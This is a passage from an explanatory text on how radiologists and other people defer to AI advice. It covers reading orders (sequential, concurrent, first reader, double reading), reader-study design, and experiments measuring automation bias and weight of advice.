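The false marks clearly raised the inexperienced readers' suspicion ratings, while the changes in the other two groups' ratings were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that experience protects against automation bias, but it also fits good use of evidence. The inexperienced readers missed almost a third of the aneurysms on their own, so they had much more to gain from the AI than the other groups did. With its help, they found about 11 more aneurysms across their combined readings, but also recommended 12 more follow-up MRI scans for places it had wrongly marked, a trade-off many patients would accept.

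It would look much worse in ordinary practice. Because only about 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, false marks would greatly outnumber real ones, and a sensible reader would give each mark less weight. The radiologists in the study had little chance to learn this. Before they began, the researchers showed them five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust in it. As with the claim of 85% accuracy, it is hard to blame the readers for believing what they were taught. Testing a group that knew its marks were random would show how much of the suspicion came from the marks alone. The study also had only three readers at each level, too few to show how far the pattern extends to other radiologists.

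Some reliance may involve neither anchoring nor belief in the AI. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. If only their recommendations were recorded, they would appear to have been persuaded. Kim and colleagues recorded the suspicion rating separately from the recommendation, so readers can distinguish a radiologist who changed their mind from one who was only being careful.

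## How do radiologists read before seeing the computer's output?

The radiologists in the aneurysm study had to look at the AI's marks before the original images, so they never judged a marked scan without the AI's influence. In other arrangements, radiologists see the computer's output at a different point, and the timing determines which of the three quantities researchers can record.

| Arrangement | What happens | First judgment | Advice | Final judgment |
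|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading (computer as second reader) | The radiologist reads, then sees the output and may revise | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Concurrent reading | The radiologist sees the images and the output together | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| Computer as first reader | The radiologist checks only what the computer reports | Missing | Recorded | Only for what the computer reported |
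| Independent double reading with arbitration | The radiologist and the computer read separately, and others settle disagreements | Recorded | Recorded, but hidden from the radiologist | Made by the arbitrators, if there is a disagreement |

Sequential reading gives an analyst everything needed to calculate the weight of advice or the switching rate. The software should lock the first assessment before showing the computer's output, because a radiologist who could still edit the assessment might change it to match.

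In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), the readings were sequential, despite the title. Six readers scored the scans of 100 patients for signs of prostate cancer, then scored them again immediately after seeing an AI's findings. The two trainees changed 19 of their 200 scores, the two moderately experienced radiologists 9 and the two experts 7. The AI may have influenced the trainees most, but these figures don't show how often readers changed their scores when they disagreed with the AI, and the trainees may simply have disagreed with it more often at first.

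In concurrent reading, an analyst can calculate how often the radiologist's answer matches the computer's, but not how often it would have matched if the radiologist hadn't seen the computer's marks. Some radiologists may study the images before they look at the marks, but their records look the same as those of colleagues who start with the marks.

When the computer is the first reader, nobody records a human judgment on the parts of the image where the computer found nothing. The radiologist can reject a false finding but has no prompt to look for a missed one. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, wrote that no system was yet licensed for clinical use as a first reader. They also warned that young radiologists on call might use one that way anyway and base their reports on the AI's results. A hospital that buys a system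 as a second reader therefore can't assume that its radiologists read the image before seeing the output.

Independent double reading gives the cleanest measure of agreement because neither reader can defer to the other. If the correct answers are known, it also shows how many errors the readers share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) reports independent readings of eye photographs for blockages of the retinal veins. Pairs of human readers disagreed on at most 0.3% of images, while the AI and a human disagreed on 7.3%. If the human readers had seen the AI's answers, deference could have hidden much of that gap.

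Independent double reading can't measure how readily a radiologist defers, because the radiologist receives no advice. Deference can still enter at *arbitration*, the further review that settles a disagreement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study of British breast screening, in which the human readers who made the routine decision couldn't see the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's suspicious regions on display, so their reading was concurrent. These arbitrators also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes, so a recall might reflect that lower threshold rather than the AI's marks.

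Arbitrators can also give the AI too little weight. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second human reader with AI for 50,000 women, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled the AI for some women who were diagnosed with cancer before or at their next screening.

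### How reader studies control for order and memory

To find out whether a device helps, researchers usually ask radiologists to read old cases with and without it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes recommendations for such studies. It covers software that draws attention to possible abnormalities, but not software that only helps to diagnose them.

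The FDA recommends using many readers and many cases, because a device may help some radiologists more than others and work better on some cases. Having every reader read every case gives a study the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In practice, studies often have few readers; *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014), a review of published studies, found a median of six.

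The guidance bases the order of reading on the device's intended use. For a device that works only as a second reader, it describes a sequential design, in which the radiologist reads unaided and then immediately rereads with the device's output. Because the two readings are close together, a radiologist's day-to-day variation has little effect on the comparison. But FDA raises two concerns about this design.

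A second look with the computer's output also gives the radiologist extra time, in which they may notice a missed tumour with or without the computer's help. The extra time matters most if radiologists will use the device differently in practice, for example with the output on screen from the start. A study could measure its effect by asking for a second look without the output in some cases, as in the experimental condition where people see no number after their first estimate.

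The other concern is that radiologists may *undercall*, or report too little, on the unaided reading because they know they will see the computer's output afterward. The device will then seem more useful than it is. Undercalling would also distort a measure of deference, because a radiologist who suspected a lesion but left it out of the first report would appear to adopt the computer's answer when reporting it later.

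The FDA suggests withholding the computer's output for a random fraction of cases, without telling the radiologist until after the unaided reading. Because the unaided reading might be the only one, the radiologist has a reason to do it properly. These cases should differ between readers, so that every case still gets an aided reading from someone.

Manufacturers should also justify any special rules for changing the first reading. If a study lets radiologists add findings after seeing the computer's output but not withdraw any, their switching rate will be zero wherever they reported a lesion and the computer did not, even if the output changed their minds.

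For concurrent devices, the guidance describes a *crossover*, the design used in the aneurysm study:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | Without the computer | With the computer |
| The other half | With the computer | Without the computer |

*Order effects*, such as readers becoming faster or more cautious between sessions, then cancel out, which would not happen if everyone read without the computer first.

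The sessions also need a gap, or *washout period*, so that readers forget the cases and the computer's answers. FDA recommends at least four weeks. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, summarise research in which people recognised medical images slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days.

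Many studies have fallen short of these standards. Haygood and colleagues examined 68 experiments in which memory could have biased the results. Only 22 deliberately balanced the order of the conditions, while 14 used the same order for every reader. The median gap between readings was 14 days. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a review of more recent studies with AI, found gaps from one week to six months.

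Sequential studies don't need a washout period, because the radiologist is supposed to remember the first reading when the output appears. Ponsiglione and colleagues list the lack of a washout period as a limitation of their study, but adding one would have made it a different experiment.

A crossover can show whether a device improves accuracy on average, but it measures deference in individual cases poorly. The first judgment would come from a separate session, as in the study of pathologists, so a radiologist's inconsistency between sessions could be mistaken for the computer's influence.

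The problem is worse without a balanced order. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read mammograms from 758 women without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later. Each mammogram had two separate readings per session, and almost every change between sessions went in one direction:

| | Suspicious at first, then normal with AI | Normal at first, then suspicious with AI |
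|---|---|---|
| First reading | 66 of 321 | 2 of 437 |
| Second reading | 102 of 251 | 4 of 507 |

The AI probably caused much of this, since it flagged far fewer mammograms than the radiologists had. But nobody reread the mammograms without AI, and the radiologists may have become less inclined to flag them between the sessions.

The study radiologists' threshold for flagging a case had clearly shifted before they saw the AI's output. Half of the women in the study had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Without AI, the study radiologists caught 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally screened the same women caught 61% and cleared 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually sensed how common cancer was and flagged more cases in response. FDA calls this *context bias*, and because of it,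 a switching rate from a study with many cancers may not apply to routine work.

### Comparing sequential and concurrent reading

*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) compared showing radiologists an AI's score after their first judgment with showing it from the start. Three radiologists viewed ultrasound images of 500 breast lesions and estimated the probability that each was malignant. They then saw the AI's score, from 0 to 1, and gave a second estimate. At least four weeks later, they reassessed 450 of the lesions with the score visible from the start. They reassessed the other 50 without AI, to show how consistent their own judgments were.

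The paper calls the second arrangement "independent" reading, but most researchers call it concurrent reading. The AI influenced these judgments from the start, so they were not independent in the sense needed to detect deference.

Other papers use the labels differently. *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* uses "independent" for a crossover with sessions at least eight weeks apart. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) calls the computer a "concurrent reader", although radiologists first interpreted each chest X-ray without it. Anyone comparing studies should check what the readers saw and when, rather than rely on the label.

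Barinov and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Without AI | Sequential | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

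The average gain was about 0.03 with sequential reading and 0.07 with concurrent reading. All three radiologists improved significantly on their unaided readings with concurrent reading, and none did with sequential reading.

Barinov and colleagues suggest that the explanation is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In their account, a radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis resists an AI that contradicts it, while one who sees the AI's score from the start treats it as one more piece of evidence. They note that earlier studies found little difference between the two arrangements, but those studies mostly tested software that searches for lesions. A radiologist can add that software's findings to their own without abandoning a diagnosis.

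The explanation is plausible, and it fits the egocentric discounting that psychologists find in judge-advisor experiments. But the study can't establish it, because all three radiologists did the sequential session first. By the time they read concurrently, they had practised using the AI's scores on 500 lesions and may have remembered some of the lesions and scores. A crossover would have separated these effects from the effect of reading sequentially or concurrently.

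The statistical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the reported tests compare each arrangement with unaided reading, not with the other arrangement. A significant gain in one and a non-significant gain in the other don't prove that the gains differ. For the third radiologist, the AUC was only about 0.01 higher with concurrent reading.

The sequential session allowed a more direct test. It produced a first estimate, an AI score and a final estimate for every lesion, so the researchers could have checked whether the radiologists gave less weight to scores that contradicted their first estimates. They reported accuracy and agreement between readers instead.

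Better accuracy in the concurrent session doesn't show better judgment either, since the AI alone had an AUC of 0.86, higher than any radiologist achieved with or without it.

The agreement figures suggest that the radiologists moved toward a common source. Barinov and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the lesions identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Average agreement between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.49 without AI to 0.62 with sequential reading and 0.70 with concurrent reading. When a single radiologist read the same lesions twice without AI, the two readings had an average agreement of only 0.57, which is lower than the agreement between different radiologists using concurrent AI.

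The study had only three readers, so its results may not apply to other radiologists. The paper also lists Koios Medical, which sells AI for breast ultrasound, among its authors' affiliations. A finding that radiologists gain more when they see the AI's output from the start suits the company's commercial interests, which is another reason for a larger study with a balanced order.

### When readers can see the other opinion

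Independent reading depends on hiding the other opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England whose breast screening involved two human readers. The software could hide the first reader's opinion by displaying only the word "Entered", but the second reader could turn this setting off. Second readers could also look through the paper notes, although few would have had time.

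Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader agreed in 69.8% of cases if the first reader's opinion was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. When the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader did in about 2.3% of cases either way. Seeing that the first reader wanted a recall therefore seems to have prevented about 16% of the disagreements that would otherwise have followed. Most of those cases would then have skipped arbitration.

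That estimate assumes the two groups were otherwise alike. Most screening centres either always hid the opinion or never did. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled slightly fewer women where it was hidden, so the centres differed in other ways too.

An organisation should also record whether the second reader looked at the first reader's opinion. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied a Scottish service that initially hid the first opinion but let the second reader choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. This suggests deference, but the data did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

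Germany's screening programme had a similar problem with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women whose mammograms each had two readers. For every examination, each radiologist could choose between a viewer with AI support and one without. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

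If the AI rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had judged the images. If the radiologist then found nothing suspicious, an alert marked the area the AI had flagged and prompted a second look. This is a form of sequential reading. But if the AI classified an examination as normal with high confidence, it put a "normal" tag in the worklist, where radiologists could see it before they opened the images.

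Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to the other viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function, and because colleagues could discuss suspicious cases more easily if they had all used the same viewer. But the researchers had planned to compare examinations by viewer, and the switching left a larger share of the suspicious ones in the group without AI.

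They corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that, given the AI's prediction and the pair of radiologists, had a similar chance of ending up in either group. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the correction, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7.

The correction makes the groups more comparable, but it doesn't change what the radiologists had already seen. A radiologist who switched viewers already knew that the AI had not tagged the remaining women's examinations "normal". This was valuable information, since radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with the tag (0.13 per 1,000) and 1,659 among the 105,848 without it (15.7 per 1,000). Some readings "without AI" were therefore not unaided first judgments.

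The same leak of information affects the sequential alerts. These appeared for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, or 48%, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The 48% resembles a switching rate, but the radiologists made their first judgments knowing that the examination had no "normal" tag. It also covers only disagreements in which the AI was more suspicious than the radiologist. When the AI classified an examination as normal, the radiologist saw the tag first, so nobody can tell how often it led a radiologist to drop a suspicion. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias.

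### Are people quicker to overrule an AI than a colleague?

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) deliberately showed second readers the first reader's opinion. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or an AI, chosen at random. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with the first reader's marks on screen, and could accept, dismiss or add marks. For a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the marks came from a person or the AI. One of the researchers worked for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

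| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Accuracy after second reader | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 92.8% |
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The second readers improved the AI's readings by almost seven percentage points and their colleagues' by only half a point. The AI made more errors, so the second readers had more to correct. But after adjusting for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI. They conclude that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than from a person.

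This may be weaker evidence against automation bias than it seems, because the AI's errors could have been easier to recognise. Most of the corrections removed false alarms. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. Adjusting for whether an opinion is wrong doesn't account for how obvious the error is. Isolating the effect of the source would require showing the same wrong marks to different readers and changing only the stated source.

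Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they were told whether a human or an AI had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they weren't. Those figures combine human and AI first readers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from greater suspicion of the AI.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, but none that a colleague had marked. Some of their corrections of the AI may therefore reflect a general readiness to reject its marks.

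The second readers could see the marks from the start, so the study has no independent first judgments from them and can't show how often they left an error in place out of deference.

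## Does recording a first judgment change how the advice is used?

Asking reviewers for a first judgment makes deference measurable, but it may also change how much they defer. Suppose a hospital has its radiologists record first judgments for a month and finds that they switch to the AI's answer in only 5% of disagreements. If the hospital then returns to showing the AI's output from the start, that figure may no longer apply. Radiologists may want to defend an answer they have already committed to, and they won't have one if they see the output first.

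Much of the research has the same weakness. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, point out that most studies ask for an independent decision before showing the AI's assistance, which differs from how people make joint decisions in practice. The resulting weights and switching rates describe people who judged first. Only a comparison with people who saw the output from the start can show whether the figures apply to them too.

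### Veterinary radiologists who saw the AI first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and reported whether each of 33 findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more with a red triangle. In the *one-step workflow*, 11 radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-rays. In the *two-step workflow*, the other 8 entered provisional diagnoses, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

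| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matches the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reports a finding that the AI flags | 71% | 65% |
| Radiologist reports a finding that the AI does not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The gap in overall agreement looks small partly because most dogs have few of the 33 findings. The AI flagged only 11% of possible findings, so a radiologist who never reported anything would have agreed with it 89% of the time. Among the findings the AI flagged, the gap is wider, at six percentage points.

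The two-step readers revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped one that the AI had not flagged. These 65 changes give a switching rate of about 5%.

The AI may have influenced these specialists more than that rate alone suggests. The revisions raised the two-step readers' agreement with the AI by only about 0.6 percentage points. Seeing the AI's output at once raised the one-step readers' agreement by two or three points, perhaps four times as much, if they would have started from the same level without the AI. This estimate is very rough because each group's standard error is about one point. Still, a company that measured deference in the two-step workflow and then introduced the one-step workflow could badly underestimate the AI's influence.

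The extra agreement came mostly from non-critical findings. One-step readers reported 76% of the non-critical findings the AI flagged, and two-step readers reported 65%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation.

One-step readers, who saw the AI's output at once, were two percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. The accuracy figures in the table cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the reference diagnoses, a majority vote of 10 to 13 experts, are most reliable there. At those rates, showing the output at once raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, but the one-step readers' overall accuracy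 was only about one point higher, at 91% against 90%, and the study was too small to confirm such a small difference.

The order also affected what radiologists did when they disagreed with the AI. One-step readers wanted a second opinion on 11% of the findings they reported but the AI did not flag, compared with 6% for two-step readers. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The AI can therefore influence a case without changing the recorded diagnosis, and neither the switching rate nor the weight of advice would measure this influence.

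Recording provisional diagnoses did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, with median times of 139 and 152 seconds. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so the true group averages could differ by more than a minute in either direction. Two-step readers often spent little time on the AI's output once they had revealed it. They rated the speed they gained from it at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for one-step readers, and found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%.

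With only 19 participants, one or two unusual radiologists could have shifted any of these results. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement, and used a more lenient significance threshold (0.1) than the usual 0.05. The radiologists also worked from a single image without the dog's history, and knew their answers would not affect its treatment.

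### Finding the AI's influence without a first judgment

The one-step readers recorded no first judgments to compare with their final ones, so Fogliato and colleagues used the AI's flagging threshold instead. Confidences of 59% and 61% are almost the same evidence, but only the finding at 61% gets a red triangle. If the triangles had no influence, the share of findings that radiologists report should rise smoothly with the AI's confidence. A sudden jump at 60% suggests that the triangle changed some of their answers.

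To measure the jump, the researchers fitted a regression, which for each workflow has the form:

chance of reporting a finding = a + b × AI confidence + c × flag

The flag is 1 if the AI's confidence is 60% or more and 0 otherwise. The slope b captures the gradual rise and c is the jump, which was 0.24 for one-step readers and 0.11 for two-step readers. The raw figures on either side of the threshold show the same pattern:

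| AI confidence | Reported by one-step readers | Reported by two-step readers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

This method detects only the influence of the flag. The radiologists could also see the AI's confidence figure, and if they relied on it steadily across the whole scale, that reliance would not produce a jump at the threshold. The result also applies only near the threshold, where the AI is least certain.

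The regression assumes a straight line on each side of the threshold, which can create a jump where none exists. If radiologists' own suspicions climb steeply around 60%, the estimated jump will include part of that climb. The two-step readers' result suggests this may have happened. They added a finding after seeing a flag in only about 4% of the cases where the AI had flagged one, which would account for a jump of 0.11 only if those revisions clustered near the threshold. Running the same regression on their provisional diagnoses, which the flags could not have influenced, would show how much of the jump comes from the shape of the curve. The difference of 0.13 between the workflows is more reliable than either jump alone, because both groups read the same images.

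An organisation could apply this method to its existing records if its algorithm produces a score and alerts reviewers when the score is above a fixed cutoff. It would need many cases near the cutoff, and nothing else could change at that point. If cases above the cutoff also went to more senior reviewers, the jump would mix the effect of the alert with that of seniority.

### When seeing advice first pushes people away from it

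The veterinary study fits the common expectation that people who see advice first will stay closer to it. But in the five studies of *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found that people who received advice before forming an opinion ended up close to it less often than people who judged first and then revised.

The Association for Psychological Science page *Some Advice on Advice* summarizes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a bonus for coming within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and the other half guessed before seeing the advice. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

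Suppose people are guessing the age of someone in a photograph, and the advice is the median guess, 40. People who judge first might say 36, 39, 42 and 45, and some will then move to 40 or close to it. People who see the advice first may look for signs that the person is older or younger, and settle on 37 or 43. They start from the advice but finish further from it than if they had judged first. Rader and colleagues call this the *push-away effect*. They found that people who saw the advice first had less confidence in it, were more likely to evaluate it unfavourably and searched for more cues.

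The other experiment, with 1,232 people, included advice that was far too high or too low, such as ages of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. People who saw this advice first stayed too close to it, as the usual account of anchoring predicts. Both results make sense if people start from the advice and adjust. They don't adjust far enough when the advice is extreme, but any adjustment moves them away from advice that is already a typical estimate. People who judged first were more accurate overall, and both groups did better than people who received no advice.

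An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that people who see the output at once always defer more than those who judge first. The direction of the effect may depend on the advice and on the type of decision. Moving from 40 to 43 counts as a change in a numerical estimate, but a similarly small shift in suspicion would rarely change a yes-or-no diagnosis. Participants in the age experiments also believed the advice came from one ordinary person, and they might have been less inclined to look for faults in the output of an accurate algorithm.

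### Does expecting advice make first judgments careless?

People in a judge-advisor experiment normally know that advice is coming, so they may make a rough first guess and save their effort for the final estimate. They may also be more open to the advice because they still regard the question as unfinished. If so, the published weights of advice would be too high for people who get advice they didn't expect.

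In 2022, psychologists tested these ideas in five preregistered experiments with a total of 2,019 participants. Participants estimated the carbon footprints of products in three experiments, the number of objects in a pile in one, and the number of coloured squares in a picture in the other. In the first two experiments, half the participants knew from the start that they would receive advice and could revise their estimates, while the others found out only after making all their first estimates. In the other three, the researchers told participants that the chance of receiving advice was either 80% or 20%.

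| Experiment | Participants | When the advice came | Change in weight of advice when people expected it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | After all the first estimates | −1.0 points (−6.3 to 4.3) |
| 2 | 292 | After all the first estimates | −1.6 points (−6.1 to 2.8) |
| 3 | 119 | Straight after each first estimate | +4.6 points (1.5 to 7.8) |
| 4 | 297 | Straight after each first estimate | +2.3 points (1.0 to 3.6) |
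| 5 | 1,111 | After all the first estimates | +0.2 points (−3.0 to 3.5) |

Expecting advice increased its weight only when the advice came directly after each estimate. The researchers suggest that making a whole series of estimates forces people to settle each answer before moving on, whatever they expect to happen later. In sequential reading, people normally see the output straight after each judgment, so experiments 3 and 4 resemble it more closely. Even in those two, the increase was only two to five points, which would explain little of the average weight of 39 points (0.39) that Bailey and colleagues found across many experiments.

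The evidence for careless first estimates is weaker still. Three experiments found no effect on how extreme or variable the first estimates were, and a fourth gave mixed results. In experiment 2, first estimates varied less among people who expected advice, whereas careless guessing would have made them vary more. None of the experiments showed a clear effect on how much the advice improved accuracy.

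These results are reassuring about the judge-advisor method, but less so about busy workplaces. The participants could earn rewards for accurate estimates and had no other cases waiting. A radiologist with 80 scans left to read has more to gain from rushing the first entry. Experiments 3 and 4 compared an 80% chance of advice with a 20% chance, so they may understate the difference between expecting advice and not expecting it at all. And because people who expected advice also expected a chance to revise, the experiments can't separate the effects of the two expectations.

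Events between the first estimate and the advice may matter more than the estimate or the advice itself. In experiment 1, the researchers had about half of the participants report their feelings at that point. Among people who had not expected advice, those who answered these questions gave it about 13 points more weight than those who did not. The researchers had intended only to measure discomfort, but answering the questions may have relieved it and made people less defensive about their first estimates.

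### Earlier experiments with online workers

Before the veterinary study, several experiments had compared the two orders using online workers, with conflicting results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date, and 732 people predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each person judged 40 cases. Some never saw the algorithm's prediction, some saw it at once, and others made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. The average scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect prediction.

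| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw the algorithm at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judged first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |

People who judged first made slightly better final predictions than those who saw the algorithm's prediction at once. More surprisingly, their first predictions, made before seeing the algorithm's prediction for that case, were far better than those of people who never saw the algorithm's predictions. About 70% of their total advantage over that group for defendants, and about 75% for loans, was already present in their first predictions.

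Green and Chen attribute this to training. People's first predictions about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about loans improved sharply after the first case. Seeing the algorithm's earlier predictions had apparently taught people which risk levels were realistic. This learning is useful, but it means that a first judgment can be independent of the algorithm's output for the current case and still be influenced by its output for earlier ones, as may have happened in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

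Judging first also reduced a racial disparity in how people used the algorithm. When its risk estimate was higher than the human estimate, people who saw it immediately gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. Among people who judged first, the gap was 0.07. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because Green and Chen used each person's own first prediction as the human estimate for people who judged first and the average unaided prediction for everyone else. But the racial disparity in how far final predictions departed from the algorithm's also fell, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6, and they measured this the same way for both groups.

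Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested first judgments as one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

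When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may have had little to do with recording a first judgment. A delay might work just as well, but it would leave no record of a first judgment for an auditor.

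On the same questions, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for the three forcing designs combined and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If the people who decided first did about as well as the combined figure, and their first answers were as good as those of people with no AI, they must have changed at least 45% of their correct first answers to wrong ones. Recording a first judgment may therefore reduce deference but still leave much of it in place.

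In another experiment, Fogliato and two colleagues (2021) asked online workers to predict re-arrest either before or after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. They found no anchoring effect and no difference in performance between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found less reliance loss among people who predicted first. They also found that the best attainable scores differed between the groups, which makes the original comparison of performance hard to interpret.

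Recent experiments have had mixed results. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but also led people to disregard correct advice more often. The veterinary radiologists showed the same trade-off. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), however, people who could answer first then used the AI more. The experiment gave 130 people two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer, and let them get help by clicking on prepared questions to ChatGPT. Those who could answer first clicked on an average of 1.33 questions, compared with 0.63 among those who had access from the start.

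They also answered more questions correctly (67% against 49%). But ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so using it more could only help. Struggling with a puzzle first may also have encouraged people to ask for help. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, were experts doing familiar work, and they saw the output whether or not they felt they needed it.

### Entrenched answers and placeholder answers

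Recording a first judgment creates two risks, which distort the measurement in opposite directions. One is *entrenchment*, in which reviewers stick to an answer because they have committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that their radiologists may have been reluctant to revise because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort and because people tend to favour evidence that supports a decision they have made. They also cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal had improved the outcome. Barinov and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why radiologists improved less when they saw the AI's score second.

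The effect may not be limited to specialists. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had already read product reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all when they saw an AI summary of them. People agreed with the summaries more when they saw them first. Someone who has read the reviews may learn little from a summary, so sticking with their opinion isn't necessarily stubbornness.

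The other risk is a *placeholder*, an entry that the reviewer makes only to reveal the output. Suppose a doctor would put a patient's risk at 50 after careful thought, but hastily enters 40, sees the algorithm's estimate of 60 and settles on 54. The recorded weight of advice is 14/20 = 0.7, but measured from the doctor's considered opinion it is only 4/10 = 0.4. Entrenchment lowers the recorded weight below that of reviewers who see the output at once, while placeholders can raise it. If both occur, the average weight may look reasonable even though it doesn't describe any individual reviewer.

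Placeholders are harder to recognise when the software supplies a default answer. In the veterinary study, every diagnosis started at "no" and every likelihood at 0%, and about three quarters of the likelihoods stayed there. A "no" could mean that the radiologist had ruled the finding out or had never considered it. If the AI didn't flag the finding either, the record looks like independent agreement. If the AI did flag it and the radiologist then added it, the record looks like a switch, although the radiologist may not have made a first judgment.

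Leaving the answer blank until the reviewer chooses one would remove this ambiguity, but answering for all 33 findings per image would be tedious. The software can also record how long each first judgment took. A series of two-second entries would justify a closer look, though an expert may need only two seconds for an easy case.

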